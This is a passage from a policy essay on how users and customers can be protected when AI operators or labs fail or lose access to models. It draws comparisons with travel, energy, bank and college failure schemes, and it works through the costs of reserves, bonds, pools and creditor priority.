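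An operator whose lender empties its accounts may not finish the sequence. Permissions that expire automatically would help. In September 2026, OpenAI (2026) let developers set expiry dates on the keys that give their software access to its models, and let administrators set a maximum lifetime for those keys. Banks and email providers could do the same for agents, so that a permission expired after, say, thirty days unless the user renewed it. Some agents would stop while their users were on holiday, which is inconvenient but safer than leaving a failed company's servers with access to thousands of bank accounts. The operator could also email the log to the user after each completed step, so that the latest copy is never only on its own machines.

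A successor company should receive a user's unfinished tasks only if the user agrees, and it should never receive the user's live permissions. Users should reconnect their own accounts to the new company, because a customer who trusted one firm with a bank login has not chosen to trust its buyer.

### Losing a model without a bankruptcy

Two cases in 2026 show how customers cope when a solvent company's model becomes unavailable. On 12 June, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend all access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 by foreign nationals, including Anthropic's foreign employees. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the government's letter gave no details of the security concern. The company had no reliable way to check customers' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone.

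The order followed a report by Amazon researchers who had bypassed Fable's safeguards and used it to find software flaws. Anthropic disagreed with the government, saying that other public models could find the same flaws, but it trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in more than 99 per cent of cases. On 26 June the government let some US organisations use Mythos again, and on 30 June it lifted the controls. Access returned on 1 July, after 18 days, according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026). Because of the new classifier, the restored Fable flags harmless coding requests more often, and those requests then go to an older model.

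Customers had little notice of the suspension, but their dependence on the models was limited because they had had them for only three days and Anthropic's other models kept working. If a lab failed, customers could lose all its models, including some they had used for years. Anthropic sells its models through Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds as well as directly, and had to restore access on all of them. Buying the same model from several clouds is a common precaution, but a firm that did so still had only one supplier. Anthropic's partnership with Tata Consultancy Services, an Indian company, is to give Claude to 50,000 employees in 56 countries. Most of them are presumably not US citizens and could lose access under a similar order covering every Claude model.

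The other case began when SpaceX bought Cursor, a popular coding tool, for $60 billion. The purchase closed on 14 August, according to Channel Insider's *OpenAI to Cut Cursor Off From Its Models After SpaceX Acquisition* (2026). Two weeks later OpenAI announced that it would stop supplying its models to Cursor. OpenAI's *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026) explains that the contract gave OpenAI a limited time to cancel after a change of control. OpenAI proposed 12 November as the last day, the longest notice the contract allowed, and would not supply new models in the meantime. It said it could not trust SpaceX to keep to its terms because other companies owned by Elon Musk had broken them.

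OpenAI also competes with Cursor through its own coding agent, Codex. IDC's *OpenAI’s Cursor Withdrawal Heats Up the Battle for Agentic Coding* (2026) argues that the withdrawal turned access to models into a means of competition. Both motives may have played a part. Cursor said OpenAI's models handled only about 5 per cent of its users' traffic, and its co-founder Michael Truell said it was talking to OpenAI to resolve the matter. Within hours Anthropic promised more computing capacity for Claude in Cursor, according to Euronext.

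OpenAI's help page for Cursor users shows that a model is harder to replace when it works unattended. Programmers could pay OpenAI directly and enter a personal key in Cursor. The key worked for chat and agent features on their own computers, but not for cloud agents or scheduled automations.

| Case | Notice | Alternatives for customers |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June 2026 | None | Anthropic's other models |
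| OpenAI models in Cursor, August 2026 | 76 days, as OpenAI proposed | Other makers' models, or a personal key for some features |
| GPT-5.4 in Codex, July 2026 | 31 days | Newer OpenAI models, or GPT-5.4 with a personal key |

The last row is an ordinary retirement, in which OpenAI reminded users to update their custom agents and scheduled tasks. Customers of a reseller can have the same problem. The data company Snowflake warned in *Cortex model deprecations for May 2026* that requests naming a retired model would fail after its last day. A person sees the error and picks another model, but a scheduled job may fail every night until somebody notices.

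Hengesbaugh advises companies to plan for losing a model and, where feasible, to use more than one, though he concedes that this may be costly and inefficient. A cheaper precaution is to send one request in twenty to a second supplier and compare the answers, so that the company learns which of its instructions need rewriting before it has to switch suppliers at short notice. Cursor's experience also matters to anyone buying a failed operator, because a bankruptcy sale is a change of control too. A supplier with a clause like OpenAI's might be able to withdraw just as the buyer takes over.

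### What a promise to keep old models is worth

In November 2025 Anthropic promised to preserve the weights of every model it has publicly released, and of those it uses significantly inside the company from then on, for at least "the lifetime of Anthropic as a company". It also promised to interview each model before retiring it and record its answers. Its reasons included the loss to users who value a particular model, and the speculative possibility that models have interests of their own. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, praised the promise for going further than anything at other labs, but noted that it does not give the public access to old models.

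Anthropic has since gone further for Claude Opus 3. It retired the model on 5 January 2026 but kept it available to paying users, and to developers on request, according to Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*. The company did not promise to do the same for other models, because the cost rises roughly in line with the number of models it serves.

These commitments would offer little protection in a bankruptcy. Anthropic has promised to keep the weights but not to keep running them, and the promise lasts only as long as the company does. A company in Chapter 11 still exists, so a judge might consider the promise still in effect, but it was a statement to the public that few people could enforce. A trustee could sell or delete the weights, and a buyer would not have to keep the promise unless the court required it.

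Old weights are also the easiest to protect. A model from early 2024 is far less dangerous than today's models, and few bidders would pay much for it. Anthropic could give a secure archive copies of its older models now, with the right to let researchers and former users run them if the company fails. Creditors would find it much harder to undo a gift made while the company is solvent. Some old weights may still reveal valuable techniques, so the archive might have to wait a few years before letting people run them.

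### Planning for the failure of an AI lab

Since the 2008 financial crisis, US regulators have required large banks to file "living wills", plans for closing them without disrupting everyone else. A similar plan for an AI lab would list the people allowed to handle the model weights, the security staff who must stay, the customers to warn first and the kinds of buyer that would qualify. The lab could rehearse the plan by switching off one model for an hour and seeing which customers call.

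Banks' plans for their own failure have a mixed record. Credit Suisse had one when it nearly collapsed in 2023, but the Swiss authorities arranged an emergency sale to UBS instead of using it. An AI lab's plan might also go unused, and publishing all of it would help thieves. But the list of people who control the weights would be useful on the first day of any failure, whatever the authorities then decided, and it takes almost no effort to write.

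The best argument for a government rescue of the lab itself is that too many customers would have to move at once. Suppose three labs can each handle 100 units of work and are each doing 80. If one stops, the other two have room for only 40 of its 80 units, so a sixth of all customers' work goes undone. But rivals could rent the failed lab's computers. The shortage would last until they had installed other models on those machines and customers had adapted, which would probably take weeks, not years.

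In November 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, ruled out a federal bailout, reasoning that the United States had at least five major frontier companies and that if one failed, others would replace it. Rescuing a failed lab, like rescuing any failed operator, would leave the others little reason to put money aside. If labs expected help only once they had become indispensable, they would also have a reason to make their customers more dependent.

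These arguments are strong against rescuing the company but weaker against funding a few of its functions. If the security staff left, the weights could be stolen within days, and the success of other labs would not undo the theft. The state can pay the security staff, and the staff who finish open agent tasks, while shareholders lose their money and the business is sold or closed. In return, the state should have the power to reject any buyer for the weights. If the state also ran the lab, it would own the models while having the authority to order them off the market, and customers would have no independent regulator to complain to.

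## Who pays for an orderly shutdown

Most operators are too small for any government to rescue, so the money for their last weeks has to come from somewhere else. Giving users 60 days' notice means paying for two more months of computing and wages when the operator has run out of cash and its creditors are competing for its remaining assets. Carney Hospital's patients lost most of their notice period for that reason. Holiday companies, energy suppliers, banks and colleges also fail while customers depend on them, and each sector has its own way of covering the costs.

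### Holidays

People pay for package holidays months ahead and may be abroad when the company collapses. EU law therefore requires companies that sell packages to hold security, such as insurance or membership of a guarantee fund, to cover refunds and the journey home if they become insolvent. The companies pay for this security and pass the cost on in their prices. A revised directive came into force on 28 May 2026, according to European Consumer Centre Spain's *The European Union is strengthening travellers' rights* (2026). It gives customers of a bankrupt organiser a right to refunds within six months, or nine in very complex cases, according to EUbusiness' *EU Parliament greenlights new rules on package travel* (2026). Member states have nearly three years to apply the directive. Six months is tolerable for a refund, but an AI service that stops when a cloud bill goes unpaid would need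 the money much sooner.

Britain's version is the Air Travel Organiser's Licence (ATOL), which covers holidays that include a flight. Travel companies pay £2.50 per traveller into a fund that the Civil Aviation Authority administers, according to the National Audit Office's *Investigation into government's response to the collapse of Thomas Cook* (2020). If a company fails, the fund pays to bring the company's customers home and to refund those who have not yet left.

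Thomas Cook stopped trading on 23 September 2019 with about 150,000 customers abroad. In two weeks the Civil Aviation Authority flew more than 140,000 of them home on 746 flights. The National Audit Office estimated the cost to the Air Travel Trust Fund at £481 million, compared with £10 million in a typical year. Insurers covered more than £192 million of this under a policy that had cost the fund up to £12 million a year. According to Travel Weekly's *Who can now doubt the Atol scheme works?*, the fund has not replaced that policy, presumably because insurers are reluctant.

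About 55 per cent of the customers abroad had no ATOL protection through Thomas Cook, but the government brought them home anyway, at an estimated cost to taxpayers of £83 million. It had done the same for Monarch Airlines customers two years earlier. Travellers who had paid nothing towards the fund got the same flight home as those who had, which weakens the reason to pay. The authority had planned for only 40 per cent being unprotected, because it relied on data the company supplied just before it failed. The correction added £22 million to the government's bill. A supervisor of AI operators would need to check the number of accounts every year, rather than rely on figures supplied just before a failure.

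### Energy

When a British energy supplier fails, the regulator, Ofgem, can appoint a "supplier of last resort" to take over its customers. The new supplier can claim back its extra costs, and all energy customers pay them through their bills. If the failed company is too large for a rival to absorb, an administrator keeps it running with government money.

Before 2021 these transfers cost consumers very little, according to Burges Salmon's *The energy supplier market*. The wholesale price of gas rose nearly six-fold between February and December 2021, and 29 suppliers failed within about a year. No household lost its supply, but moving the customers and covering the failed firms' missed renewable-energy payments cost about £2.7 billion, according to the National Audit Office's *The energy supplier market*. The Independent's *UK households will pay £2.7bn to cover cost of failed energy suppliers*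 puts that at about £94 per household. The largest supplier to fail, Bulb, had more than 1.5 million customers and spent 11 months in special administration, according to City A.M.'s *Ofgem must review supplier of last resort process, says Westminster body*. Citizens Advice's *NAO report underlines why Ofgem needs to beef up rules* reports that customers of failed suppliers also faced billing delays and lost some protections on their debts.

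Rising prices caused the energy suppliers to fail, but the National Audit Office concluded that Ofgem's approach to licensing and monitoring had made the failures more likely and more expensive. Ofgem had not examined applicants' finances as thoroughly as it could have. Households that had chosen cautious suppliers then helped to cover the costs for households that had chosen less cautious ones.

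The scheme is hard to copy for AI companions because users would get a different companion from a new company, whereas gas is the same from any supplier. A company forced to take over the users would also need compensation for the unprofitable ones. According to *Character.AI破产启示录* (杨, 2026), 28 potential buyers declined to take over all of Character.AI before it filed for bankruptcy. A buyer came forward for the platform once a court could sell it free of most old claims, so a regulator should try to find a willing host before appointing one.

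### Banks

Large banks write living wills at their own expense, but these plans only describe how to close a bank. The money to protect customers comes from deposit insurance, which banks fund through regular premiums. In the United States, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) normally covers up to $250,000 per depositor when a regulator closes a bank.

Silicon Valley Bank, which failed in March 2023, was large enough to have to file such a plan. Most of its deposits were above the insurance limit, and officials feared that losses there would start runs elsewhere. According to GAO's *Federal Deposit Insurance Act* (2025), the Treasury Secretary therefore invoked an exception that allowed the FDIC to protect every deposit there and at Signature Bank, which had failed the same weekend. The FDIC absorbed $16.7 billion of losses that uninsured depositors would otherwise have borne,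 according to the Congressional Research Service's *Bank Failures* (2026). It recovered the cost through a special levy that fell mainly on the biggest banks, over the industry's objections, as InvestmentNews' *Big banks face larger burden from SVB collapse* (2023) describes.

Depositors had their money back on the next working day, a better result than any AI user can expect. But regulators made other banks pay to cover the uninsured depositors. An AI operator's living will would depend just as much on outside money unless the law also required a funded account.

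### Colleges

A closing college cannot give its students their degrees early, so US regulators ask it for a teach-out plan when it announces the closure. They can demand one earlier if a college looks weak. The plan sets out how students will finish their courses, usually at another college that has agreed to take them. The closing college pays for arranging this, and the new one normally charges the students tuition. Some states also require colleges to buy a bond or pay into a fund for refunds.

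*More Than 100,000 Students Experienced An Abrupt Campus Closure* (2022), by the State Higher Education Executive Officers Association, covers 467 institutions that closed between 2004 and 2020. It reports that 70 per cent of their 143,000 students had no adequate notice or teach-out plan. According to a summary by Georgetown University, 40 per cent of students enrolled elsewhere after an abrupt closure, compared with 63.7 per cent after an orderly one. Some of this gap probably reflects the kinds of college that close abruptly. The Hill reported that at non-profit four-year colleges, about 75 per cent re-enrolled after an abrupt closure and 70 per cent after an orderly one.

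A later study, SHEEO's *A Dream Derailed?* (2023), found that students were 53.5 per cent more likely to re-enrol if their state had a rule on either teach-out plans or student records, and 94.5 per cent more likely if it had both, according to Inside Higher Ed. Students in states that offered financial compensation were less likely to re-enrol. Refunds may have helped them in other ways, but a place to continue and usable records seem to do more than money to help people carry on. Users of AI services probably have similar needs.

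Demanding a large financial guarantee from a company already in trouble can bring on the closure the guarantee was meant to cover. In August 2016 the US Department of Education, which had good reasons to doubt the for-profit college chain ITT Technical Institute, stopped it from enrolling new students with federal aid and told it to raise its guarantee from about $94 million to $247 million within 30 days. Twelve days later ITT closed every campus, leaving about 35,000 students to find new schools on their own.

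### Exit plans under DORA

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) puts the duty on the supplier's customer instead. Since January 2025, banks, insurers and other financial firms have needed an exit strategy for every outside technology service that supports a critical or important function. The strategy must allow for the supplier's failure, a decline in service quality and the end of the contract. Under the regulation (European Union, 2022), a firm must be able to leave a supplier without disrupting its business, breaking its regulatory duties or harming the service its clients receive. It must document and test its exit plans, identify alternatives, and work out how to move the service and its data.

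Suppose a bank's customer-service assistant runs on an operator's servers and the bank has classed it as important. If the operator fails, the bank should already have another supplier or enough telephone staff, and a way to recover its customers' conversations. The customers benefit without knowing the operator existed. The bank pays for this protection and, in practice, passes the cost on to its customers through fees.

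DORA does not protect someone who signs up to a companion app directly. A bank's customers cannot demand to see its exit plan, and the bank meets its duty if they can still do their banking, even if they don't get the same assistant back. Exit plans would still suit clinics that prescribe therapy programs and charities like Racing Welfare that offer them to members. Operators should also have exit plans for their own model suppliers and cloud hosts.

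### A worked example

Suppose an assistant has two million monthly users, each of whom costs 50 cents a month in computing, and the company gives three months' notice before shutting it down. If use and computing prices stay the same during that time, the computing costs 2,000,000 × $0.50 × 3 = $3.0 million. Wages for a small team and the work on export tools add $0.6 million, for a total of $3.6 million. Collected evenly over 24 months, that is $3.6 million ÷ (2,000,000 × 24), or 7.5 cents per user per month.

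Character.AI's accounts suggest that these assumptions are reasonable. The company spent $56.1 million on computing from January to August 2026, according to PYMNTS's *Character.ai Bankruptcy Exposes the High Cost of AI Companionship* (2026), or about 58 cents a month for each of its 12 million users. It spent another $19.7 million on pay and benefits, according to Bot Mutiny. Three months of computing and half of three months' payroll would come to nearly $25 million, or 8.6 cents per user per month if spread over two years.

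| Service | Monthly users | Computing per user per month | Three months' computing | Staff and export tools | Cost per user per month over 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General assistant | 2,000,000 | $0.50 | $3.0 million | $0.6 million | 7.5 cents |
| Companion with long voice calls | 200,000 | $4.00 | $2.4 million | $0.3 million | 56 cents |
| Small start-up | 5,000 | $0.50 | $7,500 | $52,500 | 50 cents |

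Almost all of the start-up's cost is staff. If it built its export tool early and gave 30 days' notice, it might need only $20,000, or about 17 cents per user per month. The companion's cost depends on how much computing each conversation takes, so a text-only mode for the last month would reduce it. Costs also fall as users leave after hearing the news. If a third of the assistant's remaining users left after each month, its computing would cost $2.1 million instead of $3.0 million.

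Even a few cents per user is a significant expense when most users pay nothing. Character.AI would have had to set aside about $1 million a month, while its total revenue never exceeded $5.3 million a month. It had about 139,000 subscribers, according to 杨, so covering the cost through subscriptions alone would have taken about $7.40 a month from each. The reserve would also have equalled about three months of the company's losses. In practice, an operator that loses money every month pays for an orderly shutdown by stopping earlier.

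A reserve collected over 24 months will be too small if a new service fails early. If the assistant in the example failed after ten months, its reserve would hold $1.5 million. After $0.6 million for staff and tools, the remaining $0.9 million would buy 27 days of computing. Fast growth causes a similar shortfall, because the reserve is based on last year's users and has to cover this year's.

### Reserve, bond, pool or priority

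A reserve is the operator's own money, held in a trust account that it can use only for closing. A bond is a guarantor's promise to pay if the operator cannot. In an industry pool, every operator contributes and the fund pays to close any that fail. Priority needs no advance payment, because the law puts the cost of closing ahead of other debts.

If a pool had 100 members like the operator in the example and five failed each year, it would pay out $18 million a year. Each member would contribute $180,000 a year, or 0.75 cents per user per month. A guarantor would have to charge more to make a profit, and would probably also want collateral from a start-up.

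| Method | Cost to a solvent operator | Money available at failure |
|---|---|---|
| Reserve | $3.6 million, saved over 24 months | All of it, after 24 months |
| Bond | More than $180,000 a year | $3.6 million, if the guarantor has not withdrawn |
| Pool | $180,000 a year | $3.6 million, unless many members fail together |
| Priority | Nothing | Whatever cash is left |

The pool is cheap because it spreads the risk, but AI operators could easily fail together, since they rely on the same investors and often on the same model suppliers. If 15 of the 100 failed in one year, the pool would owe $54 million and have collected $18 million. The companion app sector is also small, earning $150 million on phones in the first quarter of 2026, according to PYMNTS. At that rate, a one per cent levy would raise $6 million a year, and an orderly closure of Character.AI would have used up four years of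 it. A workable pool would have to include general assistants too, and their owners would object to paying for companion apps.

Pools and bonds also create moral hazard, the tendency to take more risk when someone else bears the loss. A founder who knows the pool will pay for the shutdown can spend the last of the company's money on advertising. Charging riskier members more would help, as the FDIC does with banks, and so would making each operator pay the first part of its own closure costs. A reserve avoids most of the problem, because the operator loses its own money.

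Reserves are hardest on new companies, though. A large company can easily set aside $3.6 million, while a start-up may have to give up two or three engineers. It would probably be fairest for each operator to build up its own reserve, with a pool covering the shortfall during its first two years. The law should phase in contributions on a published timetable rather than demand them suddenly as the Department of Education did with ITT.

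Priority is the weakest of the four options as a main source of money. It would not have helped Builder.ai's customers after the lender emptied the accounts. It also takes money directly from other creditors, including families with injury claims. It can be justified for exporting and deleting records, which cost little and which the estate would have to deal with anyway, but not for months of computing.

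A company losing $8 million a month would probably spend any money it didn't put in a reserve long before an injured person's family won a case. Even so, a reserve can reasonably seem unfair to injured people too, because it protects users' chats with money that might have compensated a family. The imbalance was worse when Thomas Cook failed. The company had not insured itself against claims from customers who were injured or fell ill on its holidays, so protected travellers got refunds from the fund while the injured had to wait for a government hardship scheme. Any law that requires a reserve should also require liability insurance. Any money left in the reserve after the closure should go to the estate, with injured claimants paid first.

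### Which services, and who checks

A duty to set money aside should apply where a sudden stop does serious harm and users cannot protect themselves. The thresholds below are judgements:

- companion and therapy services with more than 10,000 monthly users
- agents of any size that charge money and can act in users' bank or email accounts
- general assistants with more than a million monthly users

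Other services would owe users an export of their data and a one-sentence notice on the sign-up page that nobody has set aside money for a closure. Business customers can negotiate their own terms, and financial firms already have to plan for losing a supplier. Very small agents would need little money to shut down, because most of the shutdown would happen when their permissions expire automatically.

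The attorneys general are the obvious supervisors in the United States, but they usually act after something has gone wrong. They set conditions for a buyer of Character.AI, for instance, only after the company filed its petition. Many of them were already investigating the company, and an office that wants to shut a product down should not control the money for keeping it open.

An agency that reads company accounts should do the routine checks. Most US states already license money-transfer companies and require them to hold a bond and safe assets, so the departments that license them could also inspect AI operators' reserves every quarter. They could bar an operator from selling annual subscriptions while its reserve was short. In Europe, each country could give the task to whichever body supervises insolvency protection for package travel, and other countries could accept its certificate,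 as they do for package holidays.

An independent trustee should hold the reserve and pay the cloud host directly when the operator announces a closure or is fourteen days late with a computing bill. The money would never pass through accounts that a lender could seize, and the trustee would not have to wait for a court to open a case. Users should be able to look up the operator's certificate, as British travellers can check an ATOL number, and see how many days of service the reserve would pay for.
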